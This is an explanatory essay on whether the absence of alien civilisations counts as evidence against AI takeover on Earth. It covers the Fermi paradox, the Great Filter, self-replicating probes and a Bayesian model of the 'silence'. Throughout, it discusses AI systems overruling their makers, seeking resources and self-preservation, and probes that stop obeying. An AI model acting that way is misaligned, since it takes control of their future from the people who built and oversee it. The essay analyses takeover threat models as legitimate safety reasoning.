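# Does the absence of alien AI count against AI takeover on Earth?

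## The empty sky, AI takeover and expansion into space

Astronomers have found no trace of other civilisations, and no machine from another star has settled on Earth. Some people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) take this as evidence against an AI takeover on Earth. The galaxy is old, they argue, so if other civilisations exist, many of them probably built advanced AI long before humans could. If such systems usually seized power from their makers and then spread through space, at least one should have reached Earth by now, or we should see signs of it in the sky. Since neither has happened, perhaps AI does not usually seize power.

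Whether that conclusion follows depends largely on how often life arises and how fast anything can cross a galaxy. People had argued about both questions for decades before AI became a public worry.

The absence consists of two observations. The first is that nothing from outside has taken over Earth. The astronomer Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, called this "Fact A" and defined it narrowly as the absence of intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, which leaves open past visits. The second is that nobody sees an expansion under way anywhere else. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, described what people would have noticed, such as a rebuilt asteroid belt, a dismantled Jupiter, or heavy use of neighbouring stars even if the newcomers had left our own system alone as a nature reserve. Instead, lifeless physics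 explains the planets, stars and galaxies very well. "The silence" means both observations together.

Fact A could hold even if the sky were not empty, because a distant galaxy might show signs of an expansion that has not had time to reach us. The two claims also differ in how much they assume. Anyone can check that machines from another star do not run the Earth, but saying that nobody is expanding elsewhere requires some idea of what expansion looks like from far away. Even close to home, Hanson concedes, small colonies among the asteroids could be hard to detect.

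### From Fermi's question to "they do not exist"

The puzzle is usually called the Fermi paradox, after a lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, very probably in the summer of 1950. The physicist Enrico Fermi, sitting with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, suddenly asked where everybody was. The others laughed because they knew at once that he meant extraterrestrials. More than thirty years later, Jones collected letters from the three surviving guests in *Where Is Everybody?*. York remembered that Fermi went on to estimate the chances of Earth-like planets, of life on them and of something like humans, guessed how long high technology lasts, and concluded that visitors ought to have come long ago and many times over. York recalled him saying that perhaps interstellar flight is impossible or never worth the effort, or civilisations die too soon.

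Gray (2016) objects to the name in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*. He says that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never doubted that aliens exist, and that the phrase "Fermi paradox" did not appear in print until 1977, two years after Hart's paper. The dates suggest that the paradox owes more to Hart than to Fermi. The claim about Fermi's doubts is weaker because it relies on the end of York's letter, and York told Jones that he was hazy about those last remarks and that Jones should probably discount them.

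*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) describes the puzzle as a conflict between a high prior expectation of intelligent life elsewhere and the apparently lifeless universe we observe. The expectation comes from our galaxy's size and age. The Milky Way has a few hundred billion stars in a disc about 100,000 light years across (a light year is the distance light travels in a year). It is roughly ten billion years old, and the Sun and its planets are less than half that age, so a civilisation around an older star could easily have had a head start of a billion years.

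Hart argued that if intelligent beings lived elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised it, as humans colonised the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. He recognised four other kinds of possible explanation for their absence: space travel is infeasible, the aliens choose not to come, they have not had time, or they came and did not stay.

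Most proposals say that aliens choose not to come, and Hart had a general reply to them. A preference for spiritual contemplation over travel may explain why the inhabitants of one planet stayed at home in a particular millennium, but not why they never changed their minds in the next thousand millennia, or why the inhabitants of every other planet made the same choice. The explanation has to hold for every civilisation, because a single exception could fill the Galaxy.

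Hart doubted that aliens are absent because they have not had time to reach us. He imagined ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light to the nearest stars, where colonies would send out ships of their own. Settlers would then cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if they paused between voyages. Both times are very short compared with the Galaxy's age of about ten billion years. For lack of time to explain the absence of aliens, the first two species able and willing to travel between stars would have had to appear within about two million years of each other, which Hart thought a remarkable coincidence.

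Gray denies that this amounts to a paradox. He calls it a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that rejects a premise because something false follows from it, and such an argument works only if its other premises are true. Hart assumes that settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, take Earth along with other worlds, and stay for millions or billions of years. Nobody knows whether these assumptions are true. Gray's objection is fair, but it shows only that Hart didn't prove his conclusion, and Fact A could still make that conclusion more likely. Hart's claim also covers only one galaxy. As *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out, civilisations could be absent from the Milky Way but common in the universe, and astronomers could test this idea by searching other galaxies.

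### Machines that copy themselves

Hart wrote about living travellers and mentioned robots only once, in passing, as possible crews. The physicist Frank Tipler replaced the living travellers with self-replicating probes in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), the Catalan translation of a paper he had published in English the year before. These spacecraft build copies of themselves from material they find and send the copies on. The mathematician John von Neumann had already shown that a machine able to build any device, including itself, is possible in theory if it has the materials and a program to follow.

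Tipler's probe would carry such a machine, with roughly human-level intelligence, along with a means of braking at its destination and an engine for travelling around there. On arrival, the machine would look for raw material in asteroids and comets and use it to build copies of itself and of the rockets that brought it. It would then launch these towards the nearest stars beyond, where the process would start again. The makers would pay for only the first few probes. Tipler estimated the cost at about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme, and thought that the rockets of his day could explore the whole Galaxy in under 300 million years. He drew Hart's conclusion from the absence of such probes.

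In Tipler's view, humanity had good enough rockets but lacked the computer technology to start at once. So the argument from absence has relied on something like human-level AI since 1980. Tipler did not invent the self-replicating probe, though many people credit him with it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces the first quantitative engineering analysis to Robert Freitas in 1979 and 1980, after looser speculation by several others.

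The astronomer Carl Sagan took the other side. According to Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Sagan relied on the Copernican principle, the assumption that our position is nothing special, while Tipler appealed to Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler explanation, and neither clearly won. A species might also decline to launch self-replicating probes for fear that they would escape its control, a worry that bears directly on AI. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, replied that the same fear applies to our biological descendants, who will not remain *Homo sapiens* either, and that we should regard intelligent probes as our "mind children". This may be a reason to treat the two cases alike, but it gives no reason to think that the makers would stay in control.

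### The Great Filter

Hart had asked whether anyone else exists, and Hanson asked at which stage the path from dead matter to spreading across space fails. He listed the stages: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity as it is now and, last, a lasting spread across space. He put the number of stars in our past light cone, the places and times from which light could have reached us by now, at a billion trillion. As far as anyone can tell, none of them has produced anything that completed every stage, so at least one stage must be far harder than it looks. Hanson used the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes the whole path so improbable.

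The sky could be empty even if no single step towards expansion into space is extremely unlikely, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Hanson guessed that there are about eleven hard steps, including having the right kind of planet at the start and avoiding self-destruction at the end. If each has a one in a hundred chance, the chance of passing all eleven is 1 in 10²². Across 10²¹ stars, the expected number of expansions is then 0.1, so we would probably see none.

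An early filter lies before our stage and a late one after it, which makes a large difference to our prospects. In the example just given, ten of the eleven steps are behind us, and humanity has one chance in a hundred of getting through the last. If those ten steps were easier, at one in ten each, about a hundred billion civilisations would have reached our stage somewhere in the past light cone. The last step would then have to stop all but one in a trillion of them to keep the sky as empty as before. This is why Hanson thinks that signals or fossils from elsewhere would be bad news. They would suggest that the steps behind us were easier than we thought, and so that what remains is harder.

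A late filter therefore has to stop almost every civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues remark that if 99 per cent of other civilisations annihilated themselves, this would do little to resolve the paradox. An early discussion of the filter and AI is Hanson (1996), *Re: The Great Filter*, a mailing-list reply to someone who thought that the filter might lie ahead and that AIs would have to be benevolent for civilisation to get through it. If so, Hanson wrote, our chance of ever starting an expansion is only 1 in 10²⁰. Two years later, he guessed that most of the filter lies in the biological steps behind us.

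The filter stops lasting expansion into space, but it need not kill anyone. A civilisation that lives contentedly around its own star for a billion years has failed to pass it. Because Hanson counts machine intelligences among the possible colonists, a species could die out while its machines pass the filter.

### Takeover, extinction and expansion

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over a civilisation's future against the wishes of its makers, whether or not the makers die. People take this possibility seriously because companies are building systems that act for long stretches with little supervision, and nobody has a proven way to ensure that these systems keep doing what their makers want. Many of them also think that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation (the instrumental convergence thesis),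 so a system could end up competing with its makers without hating them.

AI takeover and extinction can happen together or separately. An AI could rule a planet and keep the species that once ruled it alive but powerless. A species could also wipe itself out in a nuclear war before building advanced AI.

Expansion is the lasting spread of a civilisation or its machines to other stars, using their matter and energy on a scale that could be noticed. This excludes a lone craft that drifts out of its home system, and a thin scatter of probes that observe and report home without changing anything. It counts as expansion regardless of who is in charge. A comparable civilisation, meaning one elsewhere that reached roughly the technology humanity has now and so could build advanced AI, might keep that AI under control and use it to settle the Galaxy. AI takeover and expansion are separate questions,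 so a civilisation could undergo both, either one or neither.

| | Expansion | No expansion |
|---|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | An AI overrules its makers, then sends out self-replicating probes and puts star after star to its own use | An AI overrules its makers and stays on the home planet, or breaks down before it can leave |
| **No AI takeover** | A civilisation stays in control of its AI and expands with its help, for instance by sending probes like Tipler's that go on obeying their makers | A civilisation devotes itself to contemplation, or destroys itself in a nuclear war (both examples are Hart's) |

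The line between the rows is less clear than it looks in the table. A species that freely hands its affairs to machines, and would do so again, has not suffered a takeover, however little it decides afterwards. Tipler's runaway probes are harder to place. They would leave home on their makers' orders and might stop obeying a thousand years later, leaving the makers in control of their own planet but nothing beyond it. If most of that civilisation's future lay in space, this would be a takeover everywhere except the home system.

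## The argument step by step, and the different conclusions drawn from it

Anyone who wants to get from an empty sky to the conclusion that AI takeover is unlikely on Earth needs seven premises:

1. Comparable civilisations arose before us, near enough for something that began there to have reached us.
2. Most of them built advanced AI.
3. If AI takeover is likely for us, it was likely for them.
4. An AI that took over would expand.
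5. It would absorb or destroy whatever it reached, including inhabited planets.
6. At least one such AI has had time to reach Earth, or to become visible from here.
7. If either had happened, we would know.

Suppose AI takeover is likely for us. By premise 3 it was likely for the older civilisations too, and by the first two premises enough of them had AI for some takeovers to have happened. By premises 4 and 6, at least one expanding AI would then be either here or within view. If it were here, it would have used up the Earth (premise 5), and if it were within view, we would have noticed (premise 7). We observe neither, so either the supposition or at least one of the premises is false. People who take comfort from the silence conclude that takeover is unlikely. But one false premise among the seven would explain the silence just as well, which is the same weakness Gray found in Hart's reasoning.

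Premises 4 and 5 are about an AI's motives, namely whether it would want to spread and how it would treat what it found. Premise 6 and the word "before" in premise 1 are about timing, and premise 7 is about detectability. If one of these last few premises is false, another can partly make up for it. For example, if expanding AIs left inhabited planets alone, the fact that none has taken over Earth would not be evidence that they don't exist, and the argument would depend on our being able to see machines at work around other stars.

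The second and third premises say that other civilisations resemble ours. The argument uses premise 3 both to predict takeovers elsewhere and to draw a conclusion about humans. The prediction seems easy to support because the argument needs only a few takeovers, and even a one in a hundred chance for each of a thousand civilisations would give about ten. The conclusion about humans is harder to support. If a thousand alien species all kept control of their AI, that is good news for humans only if humans build AI in roughly the way they did.

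### Three conclusions

People draw three different conclusions from this material and often slide from one to another.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| AI takeover is not the Great Filter | 4 |
| If takeover followed by expansion is likely for us, civilisations like ours are rare | 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 |
| AI takeover is unlikely for a civilisation like ours | All seven |

The claim about the filter rests on so few assumptions because it is nearly true by definition. An AI that overrules its makers and then spreads to other stars has passed the filter, whatever happened to its makers.

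The claim about rarity is that if takeovers followed by expansion are likely and the other premises hold, then few or no comparable civilisations arose within reach before us. It doesn't need premise 1, which its conclusion denies, or premise 4, because its "if" clause already includes expansion. The claim that takeover is unlikely needs both. Two people can therefore accept the claim about rarity and still disagree about the danger on Earth. Someone who is sure that the universe is full of civilisations will conclude that takeover must be unusual, while someone who thinks takeover is likely will conclude that we are more or less alone.

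### Why takeover followed by expansion cannot be the filter

Hanson (2010), in *Beware Future Filters*, credits this point to Katja Grace, who had just finished an undergraduate thesis on the filter. He considered which catastrophes could make up a filter that still lies ahead of us. He ruled out any powerful unfriendly AI that would leave a visible mark on the universe, because "we'd see the paperclips out there". ("Unfriendly" was then the usual word for an AI whose goals are bad for people, and the paperclips come from a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything within reach into them.) He also ruled out fast-spreading "grey goo" (runaway molecule-sized machines that copy themselves) and descendants whose values drift away from ours, because these too would fill space with something.

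That left Hanson with slow grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian government that ends growth, and hostile aliens. None of these looked likely enough to explain the filter. He counted more than 10²⁰ visible stars without one visible interstellar civilisation, so the whole filter has to reduce the odds by a factor of at least 10²⁰. If only a tenth of it, measured in powers of ten, still lies ahead, that is a factor of 10², and our chance of ever starting a visible expansion is below one per cent. He concluded that either the whole filter is behind us or some danger, on this list or missing from it, is far worse than it seems. He thought it most likely that almost all of the filter is behind us, but he wasn't willing to risk the future on that and wanted more and better refuges.

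Removing AI from the list therefore did not reassure Hanson. If a filter lies ahead, the other dangers must account for all of it.

The argument needs only a weak version of premise 4. In the earlier example with a hundred billion civilisations at our stage, suppose that every one lost control to its AI and that only one takeover in a thousand led to expansion. There would still be a hundred million expansions. Takeover can be the filter only if almost no takeovers lead to expansion. Some people do think that AI explains the empty sky, and *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* describes a version in which the first species to release killer machines leaves no other species alive to observe the sky.

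Hanson made the same point elsewhere, writing in a parenthesis that the disaster ahead can't be an unfriendly super-AI "because that should be visible". The remark prompted Gregory Lewis to explain the reasoning for beginners in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong. ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI.) He later put the post on his own site as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015).

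Lewis also gave the clearest illustration of why this conclusion isn't evidence about our own safety. Suppose a given planet has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of getting safely through the arrival of AI far cleverer than itself. With one suitable planet around each of 10²¹ stars, the expected number of civilisations is 10⁻⁷⁹. The difficulty of producing intelligent life is therefore enough to explain the empty sky, so AI isn't the filter. Yet nine civilisations in ten would fail to get through the arrival of such AI safely, and the sky would look the same if they all succeeded.

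### A late filter and a dangerous AI

Lewis later added a stronger claim to his post. He argued that the more confident someone is in a late filter, the less confident they should be that AI is a major threat, and vice versa. If AI takeover were common in a universe with a late filter, AIs would fill the sky even if only a small share of takeovers led to expansion, as in the example of a hundred billion civilisations. So takeover isn't what usually happens to civilisations in such a universe. Conversely, someone who is sure that AI is the main danger should think that most of the filter is behind us, because otherwise other civilisations' AIs would be everywhere.

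This argument is right, provided that AIs expand after a takeover, but it shows only that belief in a late filter conflicts with worry about AI takeover. It doesn't show which of the two to give up. Someone who never believed in a late filter can accept the whole argument and stay just as worried about AI.

That was roughly the reply Lewis got. One commenter said that people at the Singularity Institute, which worked mainly on the threat from AI, had always thought that unfriendly AI makes the puzzle of the filter worse and certainly doesn't explain it. The commenter suspected that outsiders wrongly assume people who fear AI must endorse every argument that makes AI look more frightening, and then refute one that those people never made. Another commenter pointed out that if the filter is late and isn't AI, then we have ahead of us an unidentified danger much likelier than runaway AI. The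 first commenter doubted this, and suspected and hoped that civilisations are rare for some hidden reason.

Lewis concluded that the silence was substantial evidence for reducing the share of existential risk (the risk of losing humanity's long-term future) that we attribute to AI. That share can fall even if the danger from AI stays the same. If AI and everything else each carry a ten per cent chance of ruin, AI's share is a half. If fear of a late filter then raises our estimate for everything else to fifty per cent while AI stays at ten, AI's share drops to a sixth.

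### Early filter or hard AI

Stuart Armstrong (2014) gives a short version of the argument about rarity in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. A civilisation with AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must strike before a civilisation develops AI. If AI is easy to build, we could already have built it or be about to. The filter must therefore lie behind us, unless AI is hard to build.

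Armstrong doesn't say whether the AI or its makers would be in charge. An obedient AI could colonise the universe for its makers as easily as a disobedient one could for itself, so his argument applies to both and is not evidence about which one humanity will get. If AI is easy to build and the filter is early, our chance of keeping control could still be anything from excellent to dreadful.

The word "hard" covers the case where advanced AI is still a long way off, leaving time for a filter to act first. A commenter objected that Armstrong's two options leave out another possibility. AI might be only fifty years away, with species tending to die out just before they develop it, which would point to human extinction within fifty years. Someone replied that different civilisations would discover technologies in different orders. A weapon or experiment that kills its inventors would therefore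 stop nearly all of them short of AI only if it came directly before AI in almost every history. One suggested example of such a technology was AI-powered weapons. The reply about differing orders seems a good one, since a filter has to stop nearly every civilisation, but it rests on a guess about how varied technological histories are.

Another reader rejected the whole idea of a Great Filter but described an early one, thinking that intelligent life is very rare because evolution on Earth needed so much luck.

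A third commenter accepted the argument but thought its conclusion too strong. If a Great Filter exists, something surprising happens somewhere along the path, so we should take seriously even explanations that sound unlikely, such as a mistake in our astrophysics. "AI could easily colonise the universe" may be a sensible best guess without being certain enough to support a proof. Armstrong's wording ("must") leaves no room for error, even though his claim rests on an estimate about engineering that nobody has attempted.

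### From the empty sky to safety on Earth

The claim that takeover is unlikely on Earth is the most ambitious of the three, and people still disagree about it. The dispute came up again in June 2026 between the economist Ben Golub, Hanson, and Anders Sandberg of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*.

Grace reached a version of this conclusion without requiring certainty about other civilisations. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, had argued that the filter probably lies ahead of us. A companion post, *SIA says AI is no big threat*, applies this to what she calls an AI explosion, in which AI leaves human control and remakes much of the reachable universe to suit its own goals. If that is in our future, our star will have passed the entire filter, and we are the first in roughly our past light cone to be in this position. But we don't know how the filter divides between past and future, and learning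 that it is very strong should make us expect more of it on both sides. This makes an AI explosion less likely, because it requires almost none of the filter to lie ahead. Grace thinks the effect is much larger for anyone who also accepts the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers share our situation.

Without that assumption, how far the probability falls depends on how hard one thought the past steps were. Someone who already believed that the origin of life could be hard enough to explain the absence of aliens on its own has little reason to move any of the filter into the future. The alternatives to an AI explosion are hardly reassuring either. Grace says that peaceful colonisation of space also becomes less likely. Humanity would be more likely to stay on Earth or die out, and the argument doesn't rule out an AI that takes over and never leaves.

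Others argue that the silence is evidence against hostile AI in particular. A machine not bound by its makers' wishes, they say, can grab resources with fewer restraints than one that has to look after them, so its absence is more surprising. This argument works only if obedient AIs would be much less visible, but a civilisation that wanted a large and safe future would also have plenty of reasons to send its machines into space.

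The fullest recent statement of the argument is a post called *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*. Its writer claims no detailed understanding of AI and finds the experts too divided to follow, so the post relies on two rules of thumb. One is Copernicanism, the principle Sagan used against Tipler, and the other is that trends which make straight lines on a graph tend to continue. Together, they produce most of the seven premises. If an AI here could become cleverer than us, acquire its own goals and take over the Earth, then the same has probably happened in countless other places. And if such an AI kept growing on trend, it would eventually change a star in a way we could see. The star might become very bright or very dim, or vanish.

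The post then considers a possible objection, Hanson's idea of "grabby" aliens who expand so fast that nobody sees them coming. The writer replies that our local group of galaxies has over a trillion stars, is almost ten billion years old and is only about 20 million light years across, so grabby aliens that appeared anywhere in it within the last 0.1 per cent of the universe's lifetime would have eaten us by now. That period is about 14 million years, and the figures support the claim only for aliens who started before it. Those aliens would have had time to cross most of the group at close to the speed of light, while later ones might still be on their way. The error makes little difference to the argument, because nearly all of the group's history came before this period.

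So one of the two rules must fail. Either we are unique, or the straight-line trends bend before anything terrible happens. The writer prefers the second option. Humanity's energy use has grown by about seven powers of ten. It would have to grow by roughly three more to reach the scale of a planet, and by thirteen more to match the output of a star, which is around the level distant astronomers might notice. Some limit must therefore stop growth within about the next five to seven powers of ten. Nobody knows what that limit is, and the writer allows that it may be self-destruction. The writer concludes that we have no good reason to worry about an AI that grows without bound, but many to worry about the Great Filter.

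This is a more modest claim than the title suggests, since it replaces one fear with another. The post's own numbers also raise a problem, because an AI could take over the Earth without using more energy than people use today. A limit that stopped growth at 100,000 times that level would keep the AI invisible from other stars but would not protect us. The writer replied to commenters that an AI would be very unlikely to turn the Earth into paperclips and then stop before anyone far away could notice. That would be odd if the AI chose to stop, but the post argues for a limit on every civilisation, which would stop an AI whatever its goals.

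In the most damaging reply, a commenter accused the writer of cherry-picking. The writer uses Copernicanism to conclude that other technological civilisations almost certainly exist, then counts the absence of their AIs as evidence against AI takeover. But civilisations that kept control of their AI, or never had trouble with it, haven't turned up either, and by the same reasoning their absence is evidence against the premise that other civilisations exist. The commenter asked whether an AI that had destroyed its makers would be any more likely to expand than a civilisation that had survived. Unless it would be, there is no reason to count the silence against AI takeover but not against the existence of other civilisations.

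The same commenter used the method to argue for the opposite conclusion, to show how easily this can be done. There are at least 10²² stars in our past light cone, so some of them probably had civilisations, and some of those surely wanted to spread. Since none has arrived, something must destroy civilisations, and AI is a leading suspect, so we should be more afraid of AI than if we had never seen the stars. The commenter calls this argument unsound because an AI that destroyed a civilisation would come here in its place. The post's original argument has the same flaw, since civilisations that survived would come here too. On this view, we should infer from the silence that other star systems are less like ours than we assumed, and give the post's argument about AI no weight.

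The writer conceded that we might be the only recognisably technological civilisation, but thought this raises the question of why we are so unusual. That is a fair question for biologists and astronomers. Any answer would explain why we see no signs of aliens, but we would learn nothing about AI from it.

The silence should still probably lower the overall probability of an AI takeover followed by expansion a little, for much the reason that Grace gives. Anyone who gives premise 1 some chance of being true has to consider a crowded universe, and there the silence does count against frequent takeovers of this kind. But the probability cannot fall far if the silence also makes a crowded universe improbable. A crowded universe is even less probable if civilisations that keep control of their AI would also expand, because something would then have to hold back both kinds of expansion.

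Another commenter questioned whether the post's conclusion should change anyone's behaviour even if it is right. The commenter argued that if everything that starts on Earth will eventually reach some limit, the time before then still matters, and that it would be better for humans to be safe and in charge when the limit is reached than for an AI to turn the planet into paperclips first.

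## Why the silence counts against expansion of every kind

The critic of *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* would give the post's argument no weight unless a takeover makes expansion more likely. A short formula shows when the critic is right, and how much a takeover must change the chance of expansion before the silence is strong evidence about takeover.

### The chance of silence

In the formula, *N* is the expected number of comparable civilisations in our past light cone, and *t* is the chance that a given one suffers an AI takeover. A civilisation expands with probability *a* if it suffers a takeover and *b* if it does not.

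A civilisation can lead to expansion by two routes. It can lose control to an AI that then expands, which has probability ta, or it can avoid a takeover and expand anyway, which has probability (1 − t)b. Adding these gives q, the chance that one comparable civilisation leads to expansion of any kind:

q = ta + (1 − t)b

The (1 − t)b term covers every civilisation that avoids AI takeover, including those that destroy themselves before building advanced AI, so b is an average over very different histories.

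For the sky to be silent, every civilisation must have failed to expand. If there are n of them, the chance of that is (1 − q)ⁿ. Nobody knows n, but if civilisations arise independently of one another, n follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of independent rare events) with average N. Averaging (1 − q)ⁿ over that distribution gives a simple result:

chance of silence = exp(−Nq)

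Here Nq is the expected number of expansions, and exp(−x) means 1 divided by eˣ, where e is about 2.718. If Nq is 1, the chance of seeing no expansions is 37 per cent. If Nq is 10, the chance is about one in 22,000, and if Nq is 100, it is less than one in 10⁴³.

The formula assumes that any expansion would have reached Earth or become visible from here. It also assumes that civilisations are independent of one another, which isn't quite true, since an early expansion would stop later civilisations from arising in its path. But that interference begins only with the first expansion, and the formula gives the chance that none happened.

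Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, use a closely related formula. They treat each planet that could support life, of which there are perhaps 10²², as an independent trial. A trial succeeds if simple life appears (probability r), develops into a civilisation like ours (s) and then becomes noticeable to astronomers everywhere in the observable universe (q). The chance that every trial fails is (1 − rsq) raised to the number of planets. When rsq is small, this is almost exactly exp(−Nq), where N is the number of planets times rs. The model doesn't divide q according to who is in charge, so it covers expansion in general.

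Suppose that a and b are equal. Then q = ta + (1 − t)a = a, which doesn't depend on t. The silence is just as probable if every civilisation loses control of its AI as if none does, so it isn't evidence for either possibility. Similarly, a dark window suggests that nobody is at home, but it doesn't help us guess whether tenants or squatters live in the house if both would be equally likely to switch on the light.

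### A worked example

The numbers and results in this example don't come from any published source and only illustrate how the formula behaves. Suppose that civilisations are either rare (N = 0.001) or common (N = 100), that takeover is either very likely (t = 0.99) or very unlikely (t = 0.01), and that we think these possibilities equally probable before looking at the sky. We assume t is the same for every civilisation, including ours, because otherwise we could learn nothing about our own prospects from the sky.

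The case most favourable to the argument from silence is a = 1 and b = 0, where an AI that takes over always expands and a civilisation that avoids takeover never does. Suppose we also start out almost sure that civilisations are common, giving "rare" only a 5 per cent chance. There are four possibilities:

| Civilisations | Takeover | Probability beforehand | Expected expansions (Nq) | Chance of silence | Product |
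|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Likely | 0.025 | 0.00099 | 0.999 | 0.025 |
| Rare | Unlikely | 0.025 | 0.00001 | 1.000 | 0.025 |
| Common | Likely | 0.475 | 99 | about 10⁻⁴³ | about 0 |
| Common | Unlikely | 0.475 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.175 |

The last column is the probability beforehand multiplied by the chance of silence. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possibility after observing the silence is its value in that column divided by the column's total, 0.225. The two rows in which takeover is likely add up to 0.025, and 0.025 divided by 0.225 is 0.11. So the silence lowers the probability that takeover is likely from 50 to 11 per cent.

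That is a large change, but it depends on being almost sure that civilisations are common. Someone who began with a 70 per cent chance that they are rare would lower their estimate only from 50 to 46 per cent. That starting point is easy to defend, since Sandberg and colleagues found that, given what scientists don't know, there was always a substantial chance that we would be alone in the observable universe.

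The same calculation for other values of a and b gives these results:

| a | b | Probability that takeover is likely, if "rare" began at 70% | The same, if "rare" began at 5% | Probability of "rare" afterwards, if it began at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 49% | 22% | 43% |
| 1 | 0 | 46% | 11% | 22% |
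| 0 | 1 | 54% | 89% | 22% |

In the row with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the silence leaves the probability of takeover unchanged, even though an AI that takes over is twice as likely to expand as a civilisation that keeps control. If we knew that civilisations were common, the silence would be overwhelming evidence against frequent takeovers, because it would be about 10²¹ times as probable if takeovers were rare. But even if takeovers were rare, we should expect about fifty expansions from that many civilisations, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 10²². It is far more plausible that there were hardly any civilisations, in which case the sky would be empty whether or not they tended to lose control of their AI.

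Even a tenfold difference between a and b isn't enough to make the silence much evidence about takeover. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, a hundred civilisations that mostly kept control would still produce about eleven expansions, so the silence still suggests that civilisations are rare. It starts to be significant evidence about takeover only when b falls to about a hundredth of a, and then only for someone who thought civilisations were common. The critic's claim that the silence carries no weight is exactly right when a and b are equal, and very nearly right over a wide range around that.

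In the last row, takeover prevents expansion, perhaps because the AI has no interest in leaving its home planet. The silence then makes takeover more likely, by the same amount that it made takeover less likely when the values of a and b were swapped. The silence is therefore reassuring about takeover only if a is much larger than b, so showing that a is large isn't enough.

### How much depends on the starting beliefs

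Raising the number of civilisations in the example can make the silence weaker evidence about AI takeover. If a = 1 and b = 0 as before, but "common" means 10,000 civilisations, we should expect a hundred expansions even if only one civilisation in a hundred suffers a takeover. The silence then rules out a crowded universe whether takeover is likely or not, so the probability that takeover is likely goes back to 50 per cent. A universe that crowded could be silent only if takeover were much rarer than one in a hundred. Whether the silence favours that possibility depends on how probable we thought it was before we looked.

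If t is either 0.99 or 0.01, the silence helps us tell which only if N is roughly between one and a few hundred. If N is smaller, we should expect an empty sky whichever value is right, and if it is larger, we should expect a full one. Someone whose uncertainty about N spans many powers of ten will give the range between little probability. If they spread their probability evenly over the powers of ten from 10⁻³⁰ to 10¹⁰, the silence lowers their probability that takeover is likely (t = 0.99) from 50 to 48 per cent, even with a = 1 and b = 0.

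Verendel and Häggström found a similar dependence when they tested Hanson's claim that discovering alien life would be bad news for humanity. They first gave r, s and q independent uniform distributions, which make every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The silence alone then gradually lowered the expected value of q as they increased the number of planets, and discovering primitive life on one planet lowered it much further. But they thought that a uniform distribution gives too little weight to very small values. If life requires the chance assembly of one long molecule, r could easily be below 10⁻⁵⁰, yet the uniform distribution gives that a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰. They therefore tried a distribution spread evenly over powers of ten, down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the discovery was again bad news.

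The answer changed when they linked the three probabilities. They imagined that some universes are generally good at producing complexity and others are generally sterile, and as an extreme case they made r, s and q equal. Finding primitive life then raised the expected value of q, because it suggested that we live in a fertile universe. They considered this third assumption too extreme to be a good choice, but it showed that the conclusion needs some condition on the starting beliefs. They warn that this field, unlike most sciences, doesn't have enough data to correct a poor choice of starting beliefs.

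A link between N and t would matter in the same way, because the claim that t drops out when a = b assumes that our beliefs about the number of civilisations are independent of our beliefs about takeover. Suppose someone thinks that AI gets out of hand more easily in universes where life evolves easily. For this person, the silence is evidence that life doesn't evolve easily, and so indirectly that AI may be less dangerous, even if takeover makes no difference to expansion. The inference would be valid, but the link is hard to believe, because the odds of the first cell forming seem unlikely to affect whether engineers can control their machines four billion years later.

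The rare and common cases leave out other explanations of an empty sky, such as civilisations that expand without leaving any visible trace. A commenter on LessWrong included these in a rough calculation, which assumed a 70 per cent chance that intelligence is rare, 20 per cent that it is common and visible, 5 per cent that it is common but invisible and 5 per cent that it is common but destroys itself. The empty sky rules out "common and visible". Dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.8 gives 87.5 per cent for "rare" and 6.25 per cent for each of the others. Most of the 20 per cent therefore moves to "rare", because it was the most probable of the remaining explanations to begin with.

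### Would a hostile AI be easier to see?

The silence is good evidence against takeover only if a hostile AI is far more likely to expand than a civilisation that keeps control of its AI. Here a "hostile" AI is one that has overruled its makers, and a "benign" AI is one that still does what they want. Someone defended a claim like this in a long exchange on LessWrong.

The writer argued that an alien superintelligence that doesn't have to look after its makers or protect habitable planets should win a competition for resources against one that does. So if we ever meet a machine civilisation, we should expect it to be hostile. If a hostile AI had ever arisen in the Galaxy, it would already have made the solar system part of its hardware. That hasn't happened, so no such AI has arisen. The writer saw two possible conclusions, that intelligence is extremely rare or that it has arisen elsewhere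 but never produced a hostile AI.

Almost everyone who replied disagreed, mainly because a benign AI would want to expand into space too. Making as many people as possible happy takes matter and energy, just as making paperclips does. A benign AI would also have a defensive reason to spread quickly, since a hostile one might be spreading elsewhere. One commenter said we would certainly expect a benign AI built by humans to go to the stars. A hostile AI is constrained too, since it has a goal and must avoid anything that conflicts with it.

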